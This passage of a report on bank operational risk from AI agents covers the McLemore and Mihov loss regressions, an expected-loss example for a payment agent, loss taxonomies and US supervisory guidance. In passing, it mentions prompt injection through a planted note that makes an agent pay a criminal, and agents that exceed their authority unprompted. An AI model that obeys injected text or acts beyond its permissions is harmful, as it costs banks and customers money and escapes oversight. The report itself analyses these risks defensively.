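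Suppliers can also fail at the same time. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September. Going by the times in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), both Claude and ChatGPT had problems for about 93 minutes that day. If each were unavailable 0.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, their outages would overlap for only about 13 minutes a year. The suppliers had identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

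A reserve also has to work when the bank needs it. Instructions written for one model may produce different results with another, so the bank could send the reserve model 5% of its ordinary cases every day and compare the results. The bank should also pay for guaranteed capacity, because when a large supplier fails, many of its other customers may switch to the same reserve within minutes and overload it, as TSB's customers overloaded its phone lines.

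## What losses at 36 large US banks show about AI investment

The failures at TSB, Wells Fargo and other firms show how particular losses happened, but not whether banks that use more AI lose more money overall. To study that question, McLemore and Mihov used loss records and a measure of AI use for 36 large bank holding companies, which held about 82% of the US banking industry's assets in 2018. They found that banks with more AI specialists had higher operational losses between 2010 and 2018.

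### How the study compared banks

McLemore and Mihov measured a bank's AI investment by the share of its employees who had AI skills. Other economists had developed this measure. They searched job advertisements for skills that appeared alongside terms such as "machine learning", then searched online CVs for people whose jobs, patents or publications involved AI.

The share of employees who were specialists averaged 0.065. A footnote describes this figure as a percentage, which would mean about 65 specialists at a bank with 100,000 employees. In at least a quarter of the observations, the bank had almost no specialists.

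The study has 852 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. The main regression, a method for estimating how losses vary with AI investment when other measured differences are held constant, was:

losses(i, t) = q(t) + b × AI share(i, t−1) + c × controls(i, t−1) + error(i, t)

Here, i is the bank and t is the quarter. Losses are in dollars per $10,000 of the bank's assets, and q(t) captures anything that affected all banks in that quarter. The controls include the bank's size, growth, profitability, bad loans and financial patents. The AI share comes from the previous year, so it precedes the losses.

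The estimate of b was 6.394, and the standard deviation of the AI share was 0.107. A bank with an AI share one standard deviation higher therefore lost about 68 cents more per $10,000 of assets each quarter (6.394 × 0.107), which is 24% of the average loss of $2.81. For the median bank, with $174 billion of assets, that is about $12 million a quarter.

That is large compared with an ordinary quarter, since losses were below $21 million in half of the observations. A few very bad quarters raise the average, which makes the 24% look smaller.

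Banks that invested more in AI had more loss events and larger ones. The study's estimates imply about 17% more events and a 13% higher average severity for each standard deviation increase in AI investment. When McLemore and Mihov compared each bank with itself over time, the link between AI and losses was about a third weaker but still statistically significant.

In their summary, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, Mihov and McLemore wrote that a 10% increase in AI investment would raise losses by 4%. The main regression implies an increase of only about 1.5% for a bank with average AI investment and losses.

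### Did AI cause the higher losses?

A bank with high losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them. Or a complicated bank might need more specialists and have more ways to lose money. In either case, banks with more AI specialists would have higher losses even if AI caused none of them.

To address this, McLemore and Mihov used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a bank's losses only through how much the bank invests in AI. They chose banks' past hiring ties to universities that were strong in AI research. When demand for AI specialists grew in the 2010s, banks that already recruited from those universities could hire specialists more easily.

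The instrument is the share of each bank's scientists and engineers in 2010 who had graduated from such universities. The universities are classified by their AI research between 2005 and 2009, before most companies took a commercial interest in AI.

The method first predicts each bank's AI share from these ties and the controls, then tests whether the predicted share is linked to losses. The predicted share was linked to losses, and the estimate of 12.8 was twice the main regression's.

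This supports a causal explanation only if the hiring ties affected losses through AI alone. That assumption could easily be wrong, because banks that recruited engineers from leading research universities in 2010 may also have had more complex trading businesses or larger online operations, and either could produce losses without AI.

McLemore and Mihov tested some of these possibilities by adding controls for ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science, for local labour markets and regions, and for banks' losses between 2000 and 2009. The estimates ranged from 9.6 to 17.2, so none of these factors fully explains the result. But the controls cannot cover every difference between banks, and because the hiring ties are fixed at 2010, the 852 observations contain only 36 values of the instrument.

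There are two plausible explanations for why the estimate doubled. Counting specialists measures AI investment imprecisely, which would make the main regression understate the link between investment and losses. Or the hiring ties could be correlated with something else about these banks that raises losses. The study gives good evidence that AI-heavy banks lost more, but weaker evidence that AI caused the difference.

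### Losses rose about a year later

McLemore and Mihov also tested the order of events by checking whether each quarter's losses were related to earlier and later changes in a bank's AI share. Losses were higher when the bank had increased its AI share one to two years before. Older and more recent increases had no significant link with losses.

The paper interprets these losses as a temporary cost of introducing AI, while banks connect it to old systems and staff learn to use it. This is plausible, and if it is right, banks can reduce the losses by preparing for the first year or two. But AI investment was significantly linked to later losses in only one of the three earlier periods, so the timing is uncertain.

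If losses had led banks to hire AI specialists, high losses should have come before increases in the AI share. McLemore and Mihov found no significant sign of this, but their conclusion that the result "rules out reverse causality" is slightly too strong. In one version of the test, the estimate for AI increases in the following year was almost half as large as the main effect, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about 11% of the time. Their other evidence is more convincing, because the banks with the highest losses before 2011 did not go on to add the most AI specialists.

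### Which types of loss were higher

McLemore and Mihov also ran the main regression separately for each event type. The table applies their estimates to the median bank. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real link.

| Event type | Difference in quarterly losses for one standard deviation more AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | +$4.2 million | 0.047 |
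| External fraud | +$3.0 million | 0.005 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | +$2.6 million | 0.176 |
| Internal fraud | +$2.2 million | 0.313 |
| Business disruption and system failures | +$0.1 million | 0.086 |
| Damage to physical assets | −$0.05 million | 0.294 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | −$0.1 million | 0.161 |

McLemore and Mihov counted external fraud, client matters and system failures as significant. The evidence is strongest for external fraud. The evidence for system failures is thin, because testing seven categories gives about a 50% chance of at least one p-value below 0.10 by luck. Even if the link is real, system failures account for only about 1% of the extra losses.

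McLemore and Mihov suggested that AI gives criminals new ways into a bank and that biased or poorly explained decisions lead to legal claims. Another possibility is that banks with many online customers attract more fraud and hire more specialists to fight it.

### Why execution errors show no clear increase

Among loss types, execution errors arise from work most like what banks now give to AI agents, such as matching payments and updating records. McLemore and Mihov had expected AI to affect these errors but found no significant link.

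AI may still have had an effect. The estimate for execution errors is more than 20 times the estimate for system failures, but far less certain. It is consistent with anything from a fall of about $1 million to a rise of about $6 million in quarterly losses at the median bank. A few very large processing errors, unrelated to AI, could hide a moderate effect in either direction.

AI may also have prevented some errors while causing others, and the regression measures only the net effect. For example, execution losses fall when a model spots duplicate payments and rise when one misreads a form.

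A third explanation is that banks' AI specialists mostly worked on things other than back-office automation. McLemore and Mihov gave customer service, fraud detection, trading and risk management as examples of AI in banking. A bank could automate much of its payment processing with conventional scripts, without employing AI specialists. If this explanation is right, the study provides little evidence about automated back-office work.

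Because the study covers only losses of at least $20,000, it would also miss any fall in small errors.

The result is therefore poor evidence of whether agents will be safe or dangerous in the back office.

### Tail losses and weak risk management

Banks that invested more in AI also had more tail losses. McLemore and Mihov ranked losses by size relative to the bank's assets and counted those in the top 10%, 5% and 1%. An additional standard deviation of AI investment was associated with 22% to 30% more of these losses.

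The top 1% of events accounted for about 84% of the extra losses at AI-heavy banks. This is close to their share of losses in general, so AI-heavy banks did not have an unusual mix of large and small losses. But with losses this concentrated, a few huge events could change the dollar estimate considerably. The finding that AI-heavy banks had more events is more reliable, because a settlement counts as one event regardless of its size.

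The link between AI investment and losses also depended on how well banks managed risk. McLemore and Mihov used an index of risk management that reflects, for example, whether a bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole company and how well information reaches senior managers. More AI investment was associated with higher losses at banks in the lower half of the index (an estimate of 4.3, in the same units as the main estimate of 6.4) and with lower losses at banks in the upper half (−9.3).

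If this is right, good controls may let a bank use AI to reduce its losses, as well as limit the damage from AI. But the index covered only 17 of the 36 banks, and because it ended in 2013, the researchers assumed each bank's score stayed the same until 2018.

### Banks with more patents also lost more

A related study, *Financial Innovation and Risk* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2024), used patents to measure new technology. It examined 434,714 loss events at 29 large US bank holding companies between 2000 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in patenting was associated with 45.5% higher losses, or an extra $22.4 million a quarter at the median bank.

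About 44% of the banks' patents concerned payments and 25% back-office technology, such as security and communications. The study therefore covers technology closer to the work agents might do than the AI study does, but it also found no significant link with execution errors. Client matters accounted for about 83% of the extra losses. External fraud was also higher, but the evidence was weaker.

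Banks that had filed more patents before the 2008 financial crisis had especially high losses during it. New products and systems may have contained weaknesses that became expensive under stress. But a patent on payment software is unlikely to have caused a bank to mis-sell mortgage securities, so part of the link may reflect other differences between banks that file more patents and banks that file fewer.

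Frame and colleagues used a different instrumental variable, the share of technology-intensive businesses in the states neighbouring a bank's headquarters. They argued that ideas spread across state borders and encourage the bank to innovate. The result still held, but a region full of technology companies might also have more cybercriminals or more customers who bank online.

The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they share two authors, use the same regulatory data and cover many of the same banks and years. The AI study does control for patents, so its result doesn't simply repeat the patent result.

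Higher losses also don't make the technology a bad investment. Frame and colleagues found that banks with more patents gained market share, although investors did not value those banks more highly. The researchers noted that benefits may take years to arrive and that their study covered only technology the banks developed themselves.

### Studies that found lower risk

Research on Chinese banks reached the opposite conclusion. Cheng and Qu (2023) found in *Does Operational Risk Management Benefit from FinTech?* that financial technology reduced operational risk at commercial banks between 2008 and 2019, and that AI reduced it most. Dai and Song found a similar benefit at listed banks from 2013 to 2021 in *The role of banks’ digital transformation in operational risk management*, though they studied digital technology in general.

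The disagreement may be partly about what "operational risk" means. Cheng and Qu traced most of the reduction to two components, one for interest, leases and dividends and one for services. Both are also components of the business indicator, an income-based measure that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls a "financial-statement-based proxy for operational risk". A bank could score lower on such a measure because its income fell, even if it lost just as much to fraud and errors.

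Two other studies examine stability rather than operational losses, and their findings also conflict. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), whose earlier work supplied McLemore and Mihov's measure of AI staff, found in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* that companies investing in AI had steadier results. But Ongena, Drăgan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Disclosure and Bank Stability*, found that large Chinese banks that wrote more about AI in their annual reports had more volatile earnings and were closer to insolvency a year later.

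### From AI specialists to AI agents

McLemore and Mihov's data predate AI agents. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) examined generative AI at US banks up to 2025, but measured profitability rather than operational losses.

The share of AI specialists would also be a poor guide to how much a bank uses agents. A bank can buy an agent from a supplier and give it thousands of cases a day without hiring any specialists, so it would appear to have no AI investment. Another bank might employ a hundred specialists to test agents and block the unsafe ones, and it would appear to invest heavily in AI.

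McLemore and Mihov also did not trace any loss to an AI system. If a bank with many AI specialists lost money because a thief forged a signature, they would count that loss in the same way as one caused by a faulty model.

A bank could get more direct evidence by giving an agent to some randomly chosen teams before others and comparing their errors. Suppose each group handles 50,000 similar cases, and the teams without the agent make 100 errors while those with it make 50. Chance would very rarely produce such a large difference. But if only one error in 100 becomes a recordable loss, the loss data would probably contain at most one or two events per group. To see that the agent had halved the errors, the bank would need to count all of them, including near misses.

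## Which loss categories are likely to grow

An agent can reduce one kind of loss and increase another within the same job. It may make fewer everyday mistakes than the staff it replaces, but a defect can make it repeat the same mistake in every case it handles.

### Fewer errors, but a higher expected loss

Suppose a bank's staff make one million payments a year. They get 1 in 10,000 wrong at a cost of €2,000 each, so their errors cost €200,000 a year. An agent gets 1 in 50,000 wrong, which costs €40,000. But each year the agent also has a 2% chance of a common fault, a single defect that misdirects every payment until the bank stops it. If stopping it takes five of the year's 250 working days, the agent misdirects 20,000 payments and the bank loses €40 million.

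| | Staff | Agent, fault lasts five days | Agent, fault lasts one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors per year | €200,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Cost of a common fault, if it happens | None assumed | €40 million | €1 million |
| Average cost of the fault per year | None assumed | €800,000 | €20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €200,000 | €840,000 | €60,000 |

In 98% of years, the agent's errors cost a fifth as much as the staff's, but its expected loss is more than four times higher because of a fault that appears in the other 2%. A bank that used the agent for ten years would have an 82% chance of never seeing that fault.

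The result depends heavily on how quickly the bank stops the fault. The agent and the staff cost the same if the fault lasts one eight-hour working day. If the bank stops it within an hour, only 500 payments go wrong and the agent is much cheaper.

The bank could also try to make the fault rarer. But if the fault lasted five days, the agent would match the staff only if it happened less than once in 250 years, and no trial could prove that. The bank could much more easily test how fast it responds by planting a harmless error and timing how long staff take to find it.

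The example makes the agent look slightly worse than it should because it leaves out mistakes that staff share. Citibank's three reviewers all held the same false belief about the Revlon payment. But people seldom make the same mistake in every payment for a week.

### Comparing the cases

The expected yearly loss in the example is:

expected loss = (N × e + p × n × d) × c

N is the number of payments a year, e is the ordinary error rate, and p is the yearly chance of a common fault. The bank makes n payments a day, takes d days to stop the fault, and loses c on each wrong payment after recoveries. The earlier cases differ in each of these quantities.

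These failures differ in how many actions they involved. Knight Capital's program made more than 4 million trades and Bank of America's filter rejected about 188,000 claims, while the Revlon error came from one set of instructions. An agent that handles a whole queue of cases is closer to the first two, unless its permissions limit how much it can do before someone checks.

The cases are least useful for estimating the ordinary error rate, because regulators describe the work that went wrong and not the much larger amount that went well. A bank has to measure this rate itself, for its staff as well as its agents.

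Common faults, which affect many cases at once, caused the losses at Knight and the missing reports at Commonwealth Bank. Agents add new sources of these faults, such as a model update or an outdated document that the agent reads in every case.

Detection lag was about fifteen hours for Citibank's Revlon error, which the bank found by comparing payments, but almost three years for Commonwealth Bank's missing reports, because nobody had a reason to complain.

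Citigroup completely reversed its mistaken $81 trillion credit, but in the first year Bangladesh Bank recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million stolen from it. A bank can correct a wrong entry in its own books but usually cannot recover a fine.

Client matters look worst on these measures. One wrong rule can affect thousands of customers, the bank may not hear about it for years, and the bank can rarely recover the compensation or penalties it pays. Execution errors can be just as numerous, but banks find many of them quickly through routine reconciliations. Fraud victims tend to notice soon, though the money is often gone by then. An outage is obvious at once, and its cost depends on how long the bank takes to restore the service.

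### A forecast for each event type

The directions below are inferences from the cases and studies, and nobody has yet measured these effects for agents. Each direction describes banks' recorded losses over roughly the next five years, relative to what they would have been without agents.

| Event type | Frequency | Severity | Strength of evidence | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
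| External fraud | Up | Little change, apart from occasional clusters | Fairly strong for frequency | By 2029, fraud is no more common at banks with many agents, even counting refused claims |
| Clients, products and business practices | Up, after a delay | Up | Moderate, mostly from older software | By 2033, agents have led to no more compensation per customer than staff did |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Down | Up | Weak for frequency, moderate for severity | Errors do not fall where agents take over, or no agent fault costs a bank €10 million by 2031 |
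| Business disruption and system failures | Up | Up | Moderate for frequency, weak for severity | Agent outages rarely cost banks anything because staff or another model take over |
| Internal fraud | Slightly down | Unclear | Weak | Fraud by employees does not fall as agents take over their access |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Little change | Little change | Very weak | Claims over dismissals or AI hiring tools rise sharply |
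| Damage to physical assets | No change | No change | Strong | Agents that control buildings or equipment cause damage |

The evidence for likely growth is strongest for external fraud because it comes from several kinds of source. Attackers have repeatedly tricked agents in tests, and fraud was the loss category most clearly linked to AI investment in the study of 36 US banks. Risk.net's *Top 10 operational risks for 2026* ranked information security first for the fifth year running, and the firms it polled reported attacks that were harder to detect, often because of AI. The poll measures concern, not losses, and recorded fraud losses could still fall if banks make customers bear the cost.

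Under the forecast for execution errors, most banks would have fewer errors and lower costs in a given year, while a few would have a very expensive year. The average across all banks might then hardly change, even though the risk to each bank had changed a great deal.

Internal fraud losses may fall slightly because fewer employees will have direct access to payments and records. This prediction assumes that banks file an agent's false entries under other event types.

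### How well past losses predict future ones

Forecasts like these assume that past losses help predict future ones. *The information value of past losses in operational risk* (Curti and Migueis) tested this assumption on 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 large US banks between 2000 and 2017. It used each bank's losses over one year to predict its total losses in the next quarter, controlling for the bank's size, profitability and other financial measures.

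Past losses helped predict future losses. When a bank's average quarterly loss was 1% higher, its loss in the following quarter was about 0.5% higher. The number of past events predicted losses better than their average size did. A 1% rise in the number of events was associated with a 0.85% higher loss, compared with 0.39% for a 1% rise in average severity. The number of events is steadier from year to year than average severity, which one huge settlement can distort.

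The frequency of past losses predicted later losses in all seven event types, though only weakly for damage to physical assets. Surprisingly, banks with larger past losses from system failures went on to have smaller ones. Curti and Migueis suggested that this happens because banks invest in more resilient systems after a serious outage.

Past losses may be informative because they reflect a bank's controls and culture, which change slowly. If so, they will be less informative where a bank introduces agents quickly. For example, a bank that replaces its payments team with an agent in six months has a detailed loss record for a process it no longer uses. The record should remain more useful for things the agent doesn't change, such as how often criminals target the bank or how heavily courts punish mis-selling.

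Other banks' loss records also helped predict a bank's losses. When loss events became 1% more frequent across the other banks, a bank's own losses in the next quarter were about 0.6% higher, even after allowing for its own history. Pooled records could be especially valuable for agents. If 50 banks each used the agent in the payment example and their faults were unrelated, together they would see about one fault a year, while a single bank would wait 50 years on average to see one.

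### What the critics say

In *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements*, Sands, Liao and Ma (2016) criticised Curti and Migueis's earlier paper, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016). They accepted that past losses predict the frequent kinds of loss, but argued that they don't predict the extreme events that account for most of the money lost. Three scandals, over mortgage-backed securities, auction-rate securities and British payment protection insurance, accounted for most of the $347 billion in regulatory settlements and fines they counted from 2008 to 2016. A forecast based on earlier losses would have badly underestimated these costs, and one made afterwards might be too high.

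Sands had run the bank Standard Chartered and still held shares in it, so he had an interest in how regulators use past losses. His objection is still a good one, and the later paper by Curti and Migueis answers only part of it. They used the logarithm of losses, which reduces the influence of extreme events. They also predicted unusually bad quarters and found that past losses still helped. They called these one-in-20-year losses, but their data are quarterly. A bank would therefore exceed that level about once in five years, whereas the fault in the payment example happens once in 50 years.

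Sands and colleagues also warned that a single scandal can produce a series of losses that seem to predict each other. Regulators, for example, fined banks over several years for rigging the Libor interest rate. The later paper mostly dates losses by when the event occurred. This should reduce the problem, but it creates another because a bank often doesn't know about a loss until years after the event.

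When Curti and Migueis used accounting dates instead, the main results held and the effect of past severity more than doubled. They thought this was because the losses were then closer together in time. Several payments for the same case could also help explain it.

*CRR3*, a paper by AFME, a lobby group for European banks, cited the same research to argue that historical losses are not a robust predictor. This reading is selective, because Curti and Migueis found that total losses more than three years old added almost nothing to the forecast but more recent losses improved it considerably. AFME's stronger point is that banks' low losses before 2008 did not predict what followed.

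A simpler check of whether large losses recur at the same banks gives mixed results. Seven of the 20 banks with the largest losses in 2012 were on the list again in 2022, according to Risk.net's *Does Basel’s op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* All seven are among the world's most systemically important banks, so they may reappear mainly because they are big. Credit Suisse, which came close to failure after a series of operational losses, was on the 2022 list but not the 2012 one.

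### Losses that arrive late or never appear

Any forecasting method would have little data at first, because losses take time to appear in the accounts. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, measured these delays in more than 700,000 events that banks had reported to ORX.

| Event type | Average days from occurrence to discovery | Average days from discovery to the accounts |
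|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 261 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 254 | 143 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 165 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 77 | 63 |
| Damage to physical assets | 60 | 132 |
| All events | 251 | 184 |

At these speeds, a system failure in January 2026 would appear in the accounts in May 2026, but unsuitable advice given that month would not appear until about April 2028. The first few years of data on agents will therefore contain mostly outages and frauds, even if bad advice eventually costs more.

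The largest cases take even longer. An average across all events doesn't show this, because it gives a €25,000 complaint the same weight as a billion-euro settlement. Sands and colleagues found a median of six years between the start of an event and its publication or settlement in publicly reported losses, which tend to be large. A major scandal that an agent started in 2026 might not become public until 2032. The forecast for client matters therefore needs longer to test than the others.

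Small errors may never appear in loss records. In the payment example, every ordinary error costs €2,000, far below the usual €20,000 reporting threshold. The bank's loss data would show no losses for the staff. For the agent, it would show none in most years and then a single loss of €40 million. The data would omit the agent's €160,000 advantage in ordinary years. Loss records can therefore make agents look either worse or better than they are.

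### AI failures in public records

Companies report very few AI incidents in their filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 publicly recorded AI incidents with 18,229 SEC filings. For 1,901 incidents, the study had filings by a company involved from both before and after the event. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

Companies that only used an AI system were also less likely to have mentioned the relevant type of risk beforehand (24% of cases) than companies that only supplied one (58%). Most banks that buy agents are in the first group. However, the figures cover all industries, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents, so the rate for banks could be quite different.

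The one search that focused on finance found even less. *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, which the technology company HCLTech produced with the consultancy Oxford Economics, reported no explicit reference to an AI incident in the filings it analysed. The filings came from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, according to Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown*. A search for explicit references would miss a filing in which a bank described an agent's mistake as a "processing error".

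This silence does not mean that banks are hiding serious failures, because companies only have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. The €40 million fault in the example would cost a bank that earns €10 billion a year 0.4% of its annual profit, and the bank might properly leave it out.

Public incident databases depend largely on news reports, so they are likely to miss errors that affect only the firm. The AI Incident Database's *Financial institutions* page includes a $255,000 property scam that used AI-written emails and a German firm's poor explanations for automated credit-card refusals. Both became known because somebody outside the firm was affected. If an agent posts payments to the wrong internal account and staff correct them a week later, journalists are unlikely to hear of it.

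Regulators know more about AI trading incidents than the public does. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) explained in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that financial firms report these incidents to regulators in confidence. They searched several public databases in December 2024 and found that a number of trading incidents already described in the news or on regulators' websites were missing.

Gupta and colleagues proposed a shared database in which regulators would record large AI-driven price or volume movements. To protect confidential information, it would omit all dates and times, so nobody could use it to calculate how long each fault lasted. That duration determines whether the agent in the payment example costs more or less than the staff. The database could record the duration in minutes without revealing the date. Gupta and colleagues tested their design only on invented incidents, so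 their results do not show how common real ones are.

### Where published lists of AI risks disagree

Several organisations have tried to fit AI risks into the categories banks already use. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* used ORX's reference taxonomy, which is more detailed than Basel's seven event types, with separate headings for areas such as model risk and third parties. Deloitte found that AI affects many of these areas and one incident often spans several. It also argued that some "AI native" risks, including prompt injection and hallucination (a confident but false output), don't fit any of the main categories.

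*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) objects to lists that treat prompt injection and hallucination as risks. It classes them as causes, and the risk as the event that follows, such as an unauthorised payment. An event may have several causes, but a bank should give it only one primary category so that it doesn't count the loss twice.

HCLTech proposed five types of incident: operational failures, decision-support errors, trading anomalies, fraud or misuse, and compliance or privacy failures. The table classifies two invented incidents under each scheme. Some placements are judgement calls because the published descriptions are short.

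| Scheme | A planted note makes an agent pay a criminal | An agent invents a refund rule and misleads customers |
|---|---|---|
| Basel | External fraud | Clients, products and business practices |
| Deloitte | Prompt injection, outside the main categories | Hallucination, outside the main categories |
| Politano | Unauthorised execution | Incorrect customer guidance |
| HCLTech | Fraud and misuse | Operational failure or compliance failure |

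Politano's approach is the most useful for counting losses. Both incidents fit existing event types, since the bank lost money to a criminal in one and failed its customers in the other. Deloitte itself lists prompt injection among the threats that existing cybersecurity controls may miss, which suggests that prompt injection fits the old categories better than the "AI native" label implies.

But Politano does not fully separate causes from events. When an agent exceeds its authority, Politano calls the event "unauthorised execution" if an attacker's text led the agent to do it and an "autonomous policy violation" if the agent acted unprompted, so only the cause distinguishes the two. Politano also counts it as external fraud when a customer exploits a weak identity check to get a refund, although a criminal has misled the agent there, as in "unauthorised execution". Two banks could easily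 file similar thefts under different categories.

HCLTech's list has another kind of overlap. If a trader acts on an agent's bad recommendation, the result could count as either a decision-support error or a trading anomaly.

A bank can avoid much of this disagreement by recording the event type and the cause separately. ORX's taxonomy partly allows this because, according to Deloitte, it has a flag for AI and machine learning that a bank can attach to any event type. The EU's compulsory taxonomy has no such flag. ORX's flag would still group an agent's mistake with a fault in an old credit-scoring model, so a bank that wants to test forecasts about agents needs a separate label for agent errors.

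### Could total losses fall?

Agents could reduce banks' total losses by removing human error. People were involved in more than half of the incidents in the New Zealand bank's records, and ORX has suggested that digital processes may already have contributed to lower losses. Deloitte lists other ways AI could help, such as checking data, blocking suspicious transactions and detecting bias, but does not estimate the savings.

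The possible saving depends a good deal on the years examined. In the data Curti and Migueis used, execution errors cost about $31 billion out of total losses of more than $230 billion. If agents had halved those errors, total losses would have fallen by about 7%. Client matters cost $180 billion, so a rise of only 9% there would have cancelled the saving.

ORX's figures for 2023 are more encouraging. Failed transactions and accounting errors made up more than half of that year's losses, so halving them would have reduced the total by about a quarter. The 2023 figures may be a better guide to an ordinary year, since settlements from the financial crisis dominate the older American data. But the estimated reduction could be too optimistic, because banks have not yet incurred some of the legal costs of recent conduct.

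Agents might reduce client losses as well. An agent can check every sale against the customer's circumstances, while a compliance team might check one in fifty. It could have found many of Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts by contacting customers. But the largest client losses came from decisions about what to sell and how hard to sell it. Managers will probably keep making those decisions, and an agent that sells an unsuitable product efficiently will increase the eventual losses.

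A typical bank that introduces agents carefully will probably lose less money than before in most years. But whether banks as a group lose less over a decade depends on a few very large events and how long each one continues before someone stops it.

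## What supervisors require of banks that use AI agents, and what they might add

A supervisor can influence how long a faulty agent keeps running, for example by requiring the bank to limit the agent's payments or prove that it can switch the agent off. By late 2026 few supervisors had written binding rules specifically for agents, and most were applying older rules on technology, suppliers and the treatment of customers. Those rules suit outages and cyber-attacks better than mistakes an agent makes while every system is running normally.

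### American guidance leaves agents out

American banks test and monitor their models, such as those that score loan applicants, under guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the original 2011 guidance. The new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes AI agents and generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving".

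Banks' general duties still apply to agents. According to a footnote in SR 26-2, quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) pointed out that regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

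Including agents would have made little legal difference, because the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. The 2011 version was more demanding and, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, called on banks to review or validate each model at least once a year, obtain evidence from suppliers of how they had developed their models, and plan for disruption at a supplier. The new version sets no fixed schedule for these reviews and does not explicitly require a plan for supplier disruption, which a bank needs more than most if its agent runs on an outside company's model.

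SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This definition excludes software that simply follows fixed rules, so it would probably exclude Bank of America's three-indicator fraud filter and Commonwealth Bank's search for transaction codes. Those programs were behind two of the most damaging faults in the loss record. The guidance also omits agents, because they are new.

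The American Banker opinion piece defended the exclusion of agents on the grounds that a bank cannot fully validate a tool before launch if the supplier keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it. That fairly describes a general-purpose assistant. But if a bank fixes the model version and limits the agent to matching invoices, it can test the agent on thousands of past invoices. The bank still won't know how the agent will handle unfamiliar cases or later updates, but it can monitor both after launch.

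In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Such requests create no rules but often precede them. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In a spring report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC said banks might extend agents to "material financial decisions".

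### What American examiners ask

Examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The regulators also asked about human oversight, suppliers' subcontractors, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that shut a system down. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

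A bank can truthfully tell an examiner that it has a kill switch without knowing whether staff would use it in time. Knight Capital could have disconnected its trading program at any moment, but took 45 minutes to do so. An examiner would learn more by asking how long staff took to stop the agent in the last test and who had the authority to do so.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a more detailed guide, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new name for AI, taken from an executive order. The guide's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's program was also simple, and it was dangerous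 because it could trade without limit.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarised the controls in the OCC's guide. Before launch, a bank may document an agent's purpose, the systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. It may then monitor both the agent's average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For agents with more autonomy or more important work, the bank may also test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure. The guide also covers customers' own agents that reach the bank through its usual channels.

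The guide describes nearly every item as something a bank "may" do, and it sets no enforceable standards. It could still change what banks do, because they tend to prepare for the questions they expect from examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators had published a similar guide, with questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the OCC supervises many of the largest.

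### A higher bar for formal criticism

Examiners' questions matter less if a bank can ignore the findings. American examiners can press a bank to fix a weakness by issuing a formal criticism called a matter requiring attention. A rule that the OCC and FDIC issued on 27 August 2026 allows this only if the bank broke a banking law or regulation, or departed from prudent standards in a way that caused or could cause material financial harm. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) described this as a stricter standard than before.

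Examiners can record a lesser weakness only as a "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to correct it or tell its board, and examiners may not formally track whether it made changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026).

This could matter in cases like Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit, which cost nothing. An examiner who wanted to issue a formal criticism would have to argue that the same weakness could cause a material loss in another case. That argument should be easy to make about an agent with unlimited payment permissions. It would be harder to make about an agent with poor logs, since the OCC (2026) has told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about process and documentation.

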